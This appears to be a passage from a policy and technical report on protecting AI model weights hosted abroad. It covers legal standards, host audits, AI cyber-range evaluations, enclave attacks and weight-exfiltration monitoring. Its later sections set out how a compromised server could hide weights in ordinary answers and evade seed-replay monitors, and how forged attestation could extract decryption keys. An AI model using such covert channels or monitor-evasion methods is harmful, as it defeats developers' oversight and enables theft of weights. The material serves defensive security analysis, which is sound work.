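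The exemption covers only statements that are both sincere and reasonable. If a developer announces that its Abu Dhabi host vets every technician, and the host has forged the records, the developer can probably use the exemption. If it based the announcement on the host's sales brochure, it may have been sincere, but a court could easily find the statement unreasonable. SB 53 does not explicitly require an investigation, but a developer that did none will have trouble showing that it had a reasonable basis.

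The exemption covers only statements, not the duty to comply with the framework. If a developer promises in its framework that every technician with access to its weights will be vetted, it breaks that promise when the host fails to vet one, even if forged records deceived the developer. Promising to review the host's vetting records each year would be safer because the developer controls whether the review happens, but it would be a weaker promise to users.

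### A certificate but no visit

Suppose a Californian developer wants to put its newest model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The host sends a current security certificate from a recognised auditor. The developer asks to visit, and the host refuses, saying it must protect its other customers' privacy. The developer asks nothing further and sends the weights. Six months later, it learns that outside repair crews have been entering the server hall without an escort all along, though as far as anyone knows, nobody has stolen anything.

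**Ensuring security.** If the rule requires escorts, the developer has broken it. Neither the certificate nor the absence of a theft is a defence. Under this standard, the developer should have treated the refusal as a reason not to sign, because it could not ensure security in a building it was not allowed to enter.

The developer has probably done nothing wrong, because it had no knowledge of a violation. The refusal might be a red flag, but nothing suggests that the weights were going to a forbidden user, and letting repair crews work unescorted is not in itself an export violation. Even if a crew member had passed the weights to a foreign military intelligence service, BIS would struggle to show from one refused visit, which had a plausible explanation, that the developer was aware of a high probability that this would happen.

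If BIS applies its chip presumption to weights, a security certificate from the host would not provide enough information, because it would not normally name the people or companies that can access the machines. The developer would be presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it had resolved the question before sending the weights.

**Reasonable belief.** The developer probably loses, though this is the closest case. It could argue that the certificate was an expert's opinion and that a host with other tenants has honest reasons to turn visitors away. But a certificate covers only what the auditor examined, and the developer did nothing about the warning it got when the host refused a visit. It could have asked for the auditor's full report or proposed an independent inspector bound to secrecy. A prudent owner would have tried at least one of these to protect a copy of its most valuable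 asset. If an inspector had then visited and the host had arranged escorts for the day, the developer would have a good defence.

**Written assurances.** The developer fails if it has only the certificate, because an auditor's finding is not a promise by the host. If the host had also signed a contract with the required terms, the developer would pass without seeing the building. The refused visit would hardly matter, but the developer would have to act once it learned about the repair crews.

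Under SB 53, the result depends on what the developer published. A statement that its hosts hold current security certificates would be true. If the developer instead said that no outsider enters a room containing its weights unescorted, the statement would be false, and it would be hard to call it reasonable when the only evidence was a certificate. If the framework itself promised escorts, the developer has also broken its framework, and the exemption does not cover that breach.

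### Flexible standards and good files

Reasonable belief is the most flexible of the four standards, because the amount of investigation it requires can vary with the host and the model. A developer might do little more than read the audit reports for a site run by a US cloud company in Germany, but send its own inspectors to a state-owned site. The standard can also adapt to new methods of attack without a regulator having to rewrite a list. It also seems fairer to a developer that a determined host has deceived.

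It can also produce more inspections than a strict rule with the same penalty. In an invented example, a proper inspection costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a serious security gap from 10% to 4%, and the regulator finds every gap.

- If the developer must ensure security, it pays the penalty whenever there is a gap. Inspecting saves it 6% of the penalty on average, so it is worth the cost only if the penalty exceeds about $33 million.
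- If the developer needs only a reasonable belief, a proper inspection excuses it completely. Inspecting saves it 10% of the penalty, so it is worth the cost once the penalty exceeds $20 million.

If the penalty were $25 million, the developer would inspect under the flexible standard but not under the strict one. The choice of standard matters because the harm from stolen weights could be far larger than any penalty a regulator is likely to impose.

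However, the calculation holds only if the regulator can recognise a proper inspection. Suppose a law firm and a consultant can assemble an impressive file for $200,000 without reducing the chance of a gap. If the regulator accepts the file as a reasonable investigation, the developer gets the same excuse for a tenth of the price. The main objection to the standard is that it rewards developers for a good file, which they can produce without improving the host.

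*WorldCom* is a partial answer, since the banks had relied on audited accounts and the court still refused to rule for them before trial. But the case reached court only because the fraud was discovered and investors with large losses sued. A theft of weights can go unnoticed, in which case no court will review the developer's file. Even when a court does review it, damages, which can repay a bondholder, will not retrieve the weights.

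A regulator could deal with part of this by examining the developer's file before the weights leave, as BIS would have done under its 2004 safe harbour. It would need staff who could judge whether an inspection was thorough, since an expensive one may not be. It could also set a few fixed requirements and leave the rest to the developer's reasonable belief. For example, it could bar developers from putting their most capable models in any building that an independent inspector may not enter. The Abu Dhabi host would then have to admit an inspector or lose the business, whatever else was in the developer's file.

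## Checking the host's security

Whichever legal standard applies, a developer has to decide whether a data center is secure enough before sending any weights there. No regulator prescribes an order for the checks, but it makes sense to start with ownership, which can rule out a host before a site visit, and to finish with logs, which matter most once the machines are running.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Who can produce it | What a failure looks like |
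|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Shareholders, lenders, directors and other tenants | The host, company registries, lenders | An owner nobody can name |
| Staff and subcontractors | Everyone with access, and a vetting file for each | The host and each subcontractor | A person in the entry log with no file |
| Physical site | Floor plans, guard rosters, alarm tests | The building's owner | A visitor reaches the servers alone |
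| Remote administration | Every account and connection that can control a server from elsewhere | The cloud operator and the server maker | A shared password, or a repair firm's forgotten connection |
| Hardware supply | Serial numbers and custody records from factory to rack | Chip and server makers, shippers | A part its maker has no record of sending there |
| Network exits | Every line out of the site, with its speed limit | The host's network team and its telecoms carriers | A large test file leaves and nobody notices |
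| Logs | A live copy of entry, login and transfer records | The host's systems, sending directly to the developer | A test event that never appears |

The developer should compare the host's evidence with someone else's records wherever it can. A telecoms carrier, for example, knows how many lines it has installed at the site.

### Owners and staff

The security guidelines in BIS's 2025 rule no longer bind anyone, but they are still a useful source of questions. BIS wanted companies seeking approval for their data centres to report any shares or debts held by companies from arms-embargoed countries. It exempted stakes in some listed companies if they were below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. Debts matter because a lender can gain control of a host that runs short of money.

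BIS was looking for influence from China and other embargoed countries. A developer using a site in Abu Dhabi should ask the same questions about the Emirati state, because the host must obey its orders.

Some hosts will not know who uses the chips in their buildings. A law-firm advisory on Mondaq says that operators who only house their tenants' servers may have assumed that export controls were not their concern. It advises them to find out which chips they host, who owns and accesses them, and for what purpose. A developer should be wary of any host that has not done this, because the host can't say who else is using the building.

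BIS required a staff vetting plan covering everyone with access to the building or its systems. It wanted operators to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. That rule would not have kept out a serving officer of the host country's own intelligence service.

The developer should choose which vetting files to see by picking names from the entry log, because a list prepared by the host may omit cleaners and repair crews. It can check a random sample of names rather than all of them. If 10% of the people in the log have not been vetted, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one.

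### The building and its machines

BIS would have banned windows in the main server areas and required either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. That may be fast enough to catch someone cutting through a fence, but a technician already inside could remove a drive and leave in that time. The developer should therefore also check who can open the server cages and whether anyone searches people on the way out.

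Remote administration can bypass these physical barriers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's main board that administrators use to monitor and restart the server from elsewhere. It works independently of the operating system and can change how the machine starts up, so an intruder who controls it can operate below the level of the developer's security software. The developer should try to reach these controllers from the host's office network and from another tenant's machine, and confirm that both attempts fail.

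Old accounts deserve as much attention as exotic attacks. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote services.

Hardware can arrive already compromised. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware, the low-level software inside components, can remain after the operating system and even the disk are replaced. BIS wanted operators to agree a shipping plan with the chip supplier, keep an unbroken record of custody, inspect deliveries, and report tampering within 30 days. A developer can compare the serial numbers in the racks with the maker's shipping list, and should repeat the check after repairs. Attestation, a signed hardware report of what a machine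 is running, can later partly confirm that the machine has not been compromised.

### Network exits and logs

BIS would have required operators to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data, and to cap it at that rate. Any connection that could carry the weights out within six months would have had to be a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for answering users' questions. A one-terabyte model can be copied out in six months at about half a megabit per second. Most home broadband is much faster than that, so nearly every useful connection would have had to meet the interface requirement.

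Limits on outbound data are easier to set than to monitor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns in a gap analysis that monitoring methods that work on office networks may be infeasible at the data volumes of an AI site. The developer can test whether the host detects a large transfer by sending out a large file of random numbers, with the agreement of the host's managers but without warning the staff who monitor the network.

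Logs are most useful if the developer receives its own copy as events happen, because the host cannot then change earlier records unnoticed. The host could still tamper with the door sensor or the login system that creates the records. To catch this, the developer can send an employee through a chosen door at a set time, then check that the event appears in the log. The developer should also insist on raw records, since a monthly summary from the host would leave out whatever the host had missed or wanted to hide.

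### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP High

Many hosts will offer certificates instead of most of this evidence. Three schemes come up repeatedly.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who chooses the scope | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether a company's controls meet set criteria for security and up to four other subjects | The company | Usually a new report each year |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a sound system for managing security risks | The company | Every three years, with yearly check-ups |
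| FedRAMP High | Whether a cloud service meets about 400 detailed controls | The cloud company proposes a boundary and US officials review it | Yearly assessment, with monthly reporting |

A SOC 2 report is an accountancy firm's assessment of a company's controls, using criteria from the US accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is much better evidence. The company being assessed describes its own system and may leave out a subcontractor's controls. For example, a cloud company that rents its building can have a clean SOC 2 report that excludes the landlord's guards. The full report discloses such exclusions, which a customer can't learn from a SOC 2 logo on the host's website.

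ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it identifies its risks, chooses measures against them and reviews the results. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it must justify leaving out any of the 93 controls in the standard's annex. A developer should ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the company's choice of controls, and check that the certificate covers the data centre that will hold the weights.

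FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, and High is its strictest level. FedRAMP High is the most demanding of the three, and its assessors try to break into the system. But an approval covers a defined set of services and sites, so a developer can learn little about a cloud company's site in Abu Dhabi from the approval of its American data centres.

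BIS's 2025 rule would have applied this level of security abroad. Sites storing weights under the licence exception had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, and an accredited assessor had to attest to this every year. BIS evidently did not think FedRAMP High was enough for model weights, because it also named nine controls from the NIST catalogue on which FedRAMP is based, including guards at the entrances at all hours and trial break-ins at the building.

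All three schemes address remote intrusion and usually involve some checks on staff. None requires the assessor to find out whether a technician could extract weights from a running chip, or what the host would do if its government ordered it to open the machines. None is designed to stop an armed takeover. They also do little to prevent a partner that holds the weights lawfully from passing them on, because they examine how well a company protects data from others.

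### Break-in tests, surprise visits and new standards

In adversarial testing, the developer or host pays specialists to attack the site. An auditor might confirm that the management network has a firewall, while a tester tries to get past it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, tested its own research platform this way. Over two weeks, its staff used frontier models to search a staging version for misconfigurations, and found and fixed several real problems.

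Hosts can also limit the scope of these tests. A host may understandably put the management network or other tenants' machines off limits, but those may be the most likely ways in. Even when a test has no exclusions, a clean result shows only that one team couldn't break in within the time it had.

Unannounced inspections are better for checking guards, escorts and locked cages, because the host cannot prepare for the visit. They are poor at finding bad firmware. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a government-run regime that would combine audits, in-person inspections and government break-in tests.

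A standard written for AI data centres could also combine them, but none is ready for use in certification. Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the staff and the supply chain to a related project. A developer could use it for remote administration, network exits and logs, but would need something else for much of the rest. Guo and Tomlinson also criticise audits that rely on snapshots and want data centres to produce continuous evidence that users and exporters can see.

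The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers more of what Guo and Tomlinson leave out. It sets out 43 controls in ten families, built on the same NIST catalogue as FedRAMP, and starts with the facilities, hardware and workforce that developers must plan years ahead. The task force behind it has more than 50 participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. But the draft is only version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues think some of the gaps may need government involvement. The agenda for NIST's July workshop also included a framework for a data-centre security standard from the agency's AI centre.

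For now, a developer can use these drafts as checklists and hire its own assessor. A host that claims to be "SL5 certified" in December 2026 should have to say who certified it and against which requirements.

### How much a pass should change a belief

A check's value depends mostly on how many insecure hosts pass it. Suppose 30% of candidate hosts are insecure and 95% of secure hosts pass any check. Suppose also that 60% of insecure hosts pass a paper review and 15% pass a thorough inspection.

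Out of 1,000 hosts, 700 are secure, and the paper review and the thorough inspection each pass 665 of them. The paper review also passes 180 of the 300 insecure hosts, so 21% of the 845 hosts it passes are insecure. The thorough inspection passes only 45 insecure hosts, so 6% of the 710 hosts it passes are insecure.

Before any check, the developer should estimate a 30% chance that a host is insecure. A pass on the paper review lowers this only to 21%, so the developer learns little from it. But if a contract requires the host to hold a certificate, a pass fully satisfies that requirement, no matter how many insecure hosts hold the same certificate.

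The difference between the paper review and the thorough inspection grows with the number of hosts. If a developer picks ten hosts independently, the chance that all ten are secure is about 9% if they all passed the paper review and about 52% if they all passed the thorough inspection.

More certificates help less than a developer might hope. If a host passed two independent paper reviews of this quality, the chance that it was insecure would fall to about 15%. But if both auditors read the same policies and interview the same manager, a host that fools one will usually fool the other, and the chance will stay close to 21%.

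Nobody has published the actual pass rates, but a developer can ask an assessor how many sites it has failed and why. An assessor that has never failed a site is probably doing something closer to a paper review.

### Why a 2025 test may not support a belief in 2026

A security test measures a host against the attackers and tools that exist at the time, and AI models became much better at hacking during 2026. AISI tracks this improvement with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without human help.

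One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines across four subnetworks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The model has to chain together 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

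In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

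The Last Ones contains deliberate weaknesses and has no defenders, so a well-run host could reasonably say the result did not apply to it. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. It has automated protection on its machines, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and no deliberately planted way in. To succeed, a model must gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

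On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives its median run as 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

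The weakest attacker RAND considers, at SL1, has up to $1,000, enough for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. That attacker could not buy those runs, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. But the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects models of comparable ability with downloadable weights during 2027. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could remove its safeguards before such models are released.

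Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended data centre in important ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and a router mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models only had to obtain a password hash, which is tiny, so the result doesn't show that a model could move terabytes of weights out unnoticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. However, AISI considers its results a conservative estimate of what the two models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

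Haigh cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A host's SOC 2 report for 2025 is probably out of date too, at least where it deals with remote intrusion.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, the usual gap between SOC 2 reports. AISI does not offer the trend as a forecast, and the models it tested in the spring exceeded the trend.

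Even a very good check loses value at this speed. A host that passed the thorough inspection still had a 6% chance of being insecure. If new attack tools over the following year could defeat 20% of the hosts that had been secure, that chance would rise to about 25%, which is higher than it was for a host that had just passed the paper review.

Evidence about a host's owners and guards stays current longer than break-in test results, because a better hacking model does not change who owns the host. A developer could check owners and guards yearly and repeat the break-in tests whenever a much stronger model appears.

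### Refusals, secrecy and cost

Large cloud companies generally do not let ordinary customers inspect their data centres. Amazon, for example, has long told customers that tours would give outsiders physical access to a building that many customers share, and it offers independent audit reports instead. This concern is reasonable, since letting every customer send inspectors would also bring outsiders near a developer's weights.

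Customers can get stronger audit rights if they have enough bargaining power or the backing of a regulator. EU financial rules require banks to obtain inspection rights in contracts for critical computing services, and some European financial firms share the work through joint audits. A frontier developer renting an entire hall is in a better position than most cloud customers to demand an audit clause, and the host can less easily object that other customers share the building.

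Secrecy laws are a harder limit on these checks. In Britain, companies need permission to reveal that they have received certain surveillance orders. In 2025, newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data. Apple then withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from the UK but could not confirm the order. A host in Abu Dhabi or London could pass all seven checks while hiding a similar order, so the developer should treat compelled access as an open risk.

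Privacy law can also limit checks on the host's staff. EU law restricts who may handle criminal records, so a host in Frankfurt may be unable to hand over its vetting files. An authorised vetting firm might be able to confirm only that each person passed, which is weaker evidence than the files but stronger than the host's own assurance.

A host pays for one certificate and shows it to every customer, while a developer that wants its own inspection usually pays for all of it. If a thorough inspection cost $2 million, inspecting ten sites twice a year would cost $40 million. A developer could save money by keeping its newest models at a few well-inspected sites and relying on certificates for sites that store only older models.

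The hacking part of the work has become much cheaper. Ten runs against each of ten sites would cost $16,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, and a frontier developer could use its own strong model. The developer would still need people to supervise the runs so that the model did not damage other tenants' systems. It would also need the host's permission, which a host that refuses visits may well withhold.

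## Technical limits on what the host can take

Even a thorough inspection can miss a dishonest technician or a secret government order. A developer can also set up the machines so that a dishonest host can take less from them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), presents a design for doing this. Habryka cited it as a sign that Anthropic wanted more from its hosts than it was getting.

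The design depends on an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware makes inaccessible to every other program, including the operating system. If the enclave works, an attacker who controls everything outside it still cannot read the weights.

Suppose a developer in Virginia wants to serve a model with 1.05 trillion parameters from a data centre in Abu Dhabi that a local company owns and runs.

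### Sending the weights without the key

The developer first encrypts the weights in Virginia with a randomly generated data key and stores the encrypted files in Abu Dhabi. It encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves a key service. The host can copy the files but can't read them, and US export law may not treat this stage as an export. The developer still has to trust its own staff not to forget an unencrypted copy in Virginia, which would be easier to steal. It also has to trust the cipher for as long as the model is worth stealing, because a thief can keep the files until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

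Next, the developer decides where to run the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient. But the cloud company can technically reach the keys, and an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can rewrite the access policy.
- A key service on the developer's own machines avoids both problems, but the developer has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network.
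- A key service inside the enclave keeps the key in protected hardware from the start. RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, but some enclaves have no permanent storage, which makes it hard to keep a key through a restart.

In this example, the developer runs the key service on its own machines in Virginia, so it depends on its own engineers to build the service well.

The host then starts an enclave in Abu Dhabi containing a program that can load and run the model. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and the software beneath it, then signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint and a new public key. The matching private key stays inside the enclave. The key service in Virginia checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected value.

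This check is only useful if the chip maker is honest and nobody has stolen the signing keys. The approved program must also be safe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, points out that attestation shows which code the machine loaded but not whether the code is correct. The developer can have outsiders audit the source code and can rebuild the program independently to confirm that the version in use matches the audited one.

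Attestation does not show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven methods of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design should make diversion harder because only the enclave with the private key can decrypt data sent from Virginia. But the developer would still have to rely on the host's word or its own inspectors to confirm that the machine was in Abu Dhabi.

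If the attestation report passes, the key service encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it. A bug in the checking code could cause the service to send the key to a fake enclave, so the developer has to trust that code. The developer can log every key release and, for its riskiest models, keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

The enclave decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerators, which decrypt them in their own protected memory. The developer now has to trust the makers of both the enclave's processor and the accelerators, as well as the links between accelerators, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left outside the scope of their design.

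Those links matter because no single chip can hold this model. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have about 1.4 terabytes of memory in total, so the model fits on one machine with some room left for users' conversations. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measures the speed of seven models on a machine of this size with the protection switched on. It assumes the protection is secure, and it describes protected transfers between machines as structurally harder. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's newer B300 systems, the host still starts the protected machines, assigns the chips and runs the software that manages the links between them. The developer can check that the chips are in protected mode and that the links appear healthy.

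While the model answers questions, the developer relies on the program not to put weights into the answers, on users not finding a bug that makes it do so, and on the host not to tamper with the hardware. AMD's security model explicitly treats whoever runs the machine's software as untrusted and whoever physically holds the machine as trusted not to tamper with it, though *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that these are typically the same company.

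To end the deployment, the developer tells the key service to refuse further requests from Abu Dhabi. The host then can't load the model again after a restart, but the weights already in memory stay there until the program erases them or the power goes off. A developer that withdraws access because it distrusts the host therefore has to trust the enclave until then. The developer should also withdraw approval from old versions of the program as it replaces them, because otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, pass the check and receive the key.

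### What cloud companies still lacked

Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided "some of the guarantees" their design needed. They did not list what each company lacked, but their discussion suggests three gaps. The cloud companies could access the keys in their own key services. Outsiders had difficulty verifying the limits on what a cloud company's staff could do, although NCC Group had reviewed Amazon's limits. Some of the available enclaves were poorly suited to running a key service.

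A developer can close the first gap by holding its own keys. The second gap is harder to close abroad because a local host may have no system like Amazon's for anyone to review.

The hardware has improved since then. Nvidia's earlier generation protected several accelerators at once by giving one customer the whole group, while the B300 can protect groups of one, two, four or eight that share links. Adoption appears to be slower. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch systems of this general kind by mid-2027.

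### What physical access can defeat

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections since 2025. The table compares three of the attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What failed | How the makers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Secrecy of protected memory on current Intel and AMD servers, including secrets behind attestation | Called physical attacks outside their threat model |
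| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the server's start-up software, but no physical access | Memory isolation and attestation on AMD servers | AMD published firmware updates |
| DDRop, September 2026 | One brief visit and control of the server's software | Attestation on Intel servers and, in the default mode, the secrecy of other customers' memory; more limited effects on AMD | Called it outside their threat model |

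Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail worked on the newer type and also broke attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, because that attestation depends on the protected machine running on the main processor.

This gives a dishonest host an indirect way to get the weights. The attacks targeted the server's main memory, not the memory inside the accelerators, where the weights are mostly held. But a host that can forge an attestation doesn't need to read that memory, because it can present an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the key service in Virginia will send that machine the data key.

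In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a device built from $159 of parts to read another customer's protected memory in the default mode of Intel's technology. Intel's stronger optional mode blocks this attack, but they could still make their own rogue machine pass attestation as a trusted one. A developer that requires the stronger mode is therefore better protected against other customers, but it can still be tricked into sending its key to a rogue machine.

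The device works because the processor can confirm that the data in its memory is encrypted but not that the data is up to date, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains. No simple software patch can fix this, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM also requires new hardware, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

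By contrast, AMD could repair the flaw behind Fabricked, an attack that Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes as succeeding every time. A developer should withhold keys from machines without the update, but the check for that update can fail on older hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only way to extract the secret from which an older generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. As the title suggests, an attacker with that secret could make an insecure machine look up to date.

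Intel and AMD have a reasonable defence, since they never promised in their documents to protect against someone who opens the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address. For foreign hosting, this argument is more convincing. The industry's own aim, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, is to make theft by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack". An attack that needs only a $159 device is still economically attractive when the model cost over $100 million to train, although the host would also have to consider what it would lose if caught.

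*TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. The guarding protects against outsiders and technicians acting alone, but the guards in Abu Dhabi work for the host. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways an attacker could get the access these attacks require. A developer can reduce the risk by owning the servers, locking them in cages that only its own staff can open, and inspecting the memory after every repair. No one is known to have used these attacks to take weights from a working data centre.

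### Fourteen minutes or nearly three years

Limiting outgoing data slows down a thief who can already read the weights. At one byte per parameter, the example model takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, it could be copied out in 14 minutes. If the developer capped outgoing data at one gigabyte a day, the same theft would take 1,050 days, or nearly three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

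A cap on data leaving the machines is practical at some sites because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, one gigabyte holds 250 million tokens, or half a million answers of 500 tokens each. The cap doesn't apply to incoming data, so the developer can still send in new models at full speed.

A busier site needs a higher limit on outgoing data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of inference providers' data centres each day. With a limit of 1,000 gigabytes a day, the model's weights could leave the site in about 25 hours.

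A thief can also shorten these times. Storing each parameter in half a byte would make the model slightly worse but cut the three years to about a year and a half. If the developer had ten sites, each with a cap of one gigabyte a day, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth of the model from each and finish in 105 days.

The cap is a real obstacle to an intruder working from another country, who can only get the weights out over the network. The intruder would have to defeat the cap as well as steal the weights, and the developer can make that harder by enforcing the cap on a separate device that the servers can't control.

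The cap is much less effective against the host, which owns the routers and the building and can raise the limit, connect the servers to another line or attach a drive. The host can also remove hardware, but it gets only encrypted disks unless it keeps the machine running. The developer could put its own locked device on the line out of the building, but the host could connect something behind it. The host also doesn't need to send the weights anywhere if it can read them in Abu Dhabi.

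### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

An intruder who can't exceed the cap might hide the weights in the site's normal answers. A language model usually has several plausible next words and picks one partly at random. A compromised server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and the answer would still read normally.

To detect an intruder hiding stolen weights in a model's answers, Rinberg and colleagues propose that the server record the seed, the number that determines its random choices. A trusted machine would later rerun a random sample of answers with the same model and seed, and check whether it would have chosen the same words. The words occasionally differ even when no one has tampered with the server, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the intruder has to make any changes look like those differences.

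Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for a model with 30 billion parameters, this would reduce the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, slowing theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model at 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. At one gigabyte a day, stealing the example model would take about 575 years.

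The paper gives a false-alarm rate of 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, a site that sends 250 million tokens a day would have 2.5 million false alarms a day at the first rate and 25,000 at the second.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 method with an alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every stream of honest answers and completely missed an intruder who did not know the seed. The test was somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, but a developer would have to solve that problem before using the method.

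The paper's own monitor adds up evidence across whole answers and is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%. On four models, it caught the same kind of intruder after a median of 6 to 14 answers and raised no false alarms on honest traffic.

An intruder who knows the seed can hide much better by changing only words where two choices were almost tied. On one model, the monitor failed to detect such an intruder within 250 answers when the intruder sent about 0.03 bits per token. Even if the monitor never detected the intruder, sending 8.4 trillion bits at that rate would take about 276 trillion tokens, or about seven and a half years of output from a site producing 100 billion tokens a day.

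Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets can still get out. One such secret is the data key that unlocks the weights, which might be only 256 bits long. At the same rate, an intruder could send it in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. An intruder who had already copied the encrypted files from storage would then have the whole model, and the host already has those files. The developer should therefore make the program erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and limit downloads of the encrypted files as strictly as it limits the servers.

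Output checking depends on assumptions that a dishonest host can break. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no unrestricted physical access, has no hidden channel such as the timing of messages, and cannot predict which answers will be checked. They also assume that the logs are complete. Even if the developer does the checking in Virginia, a host that controls the network in Abu Dhabi can send data that never appears in the logs. The largest model tested had about 32 billion parameters, roughly a thirtieth the size of the one in the example. Differences between honest runs also varied a lot from model to model, so the developer would have to calibrate the monitor for each deployment.

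### Which model to send

The developer can also limit what the host could take by choosing which models to put on the host's servers. It might send its strongest model, send only a smaller one, or keep all its weights in its home country and let users in Abu Dhabi connect remotely.

| Choice | Delay | Service | Local control | What a theft at the site would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | Shortest | Best answers, and users' data can stay in the country | Limited while the developer holds the keys | The developer's best model |
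| Smaller model | Shortest | Weaker on hard tasks, and users' data can stay in the country | Limited while the developer holds the keys | A less valuable model |
| Remote access only | At least about 0.11 seconds more per request | Best answers, but data goes abroad and users depend on the connection | None | No weights |

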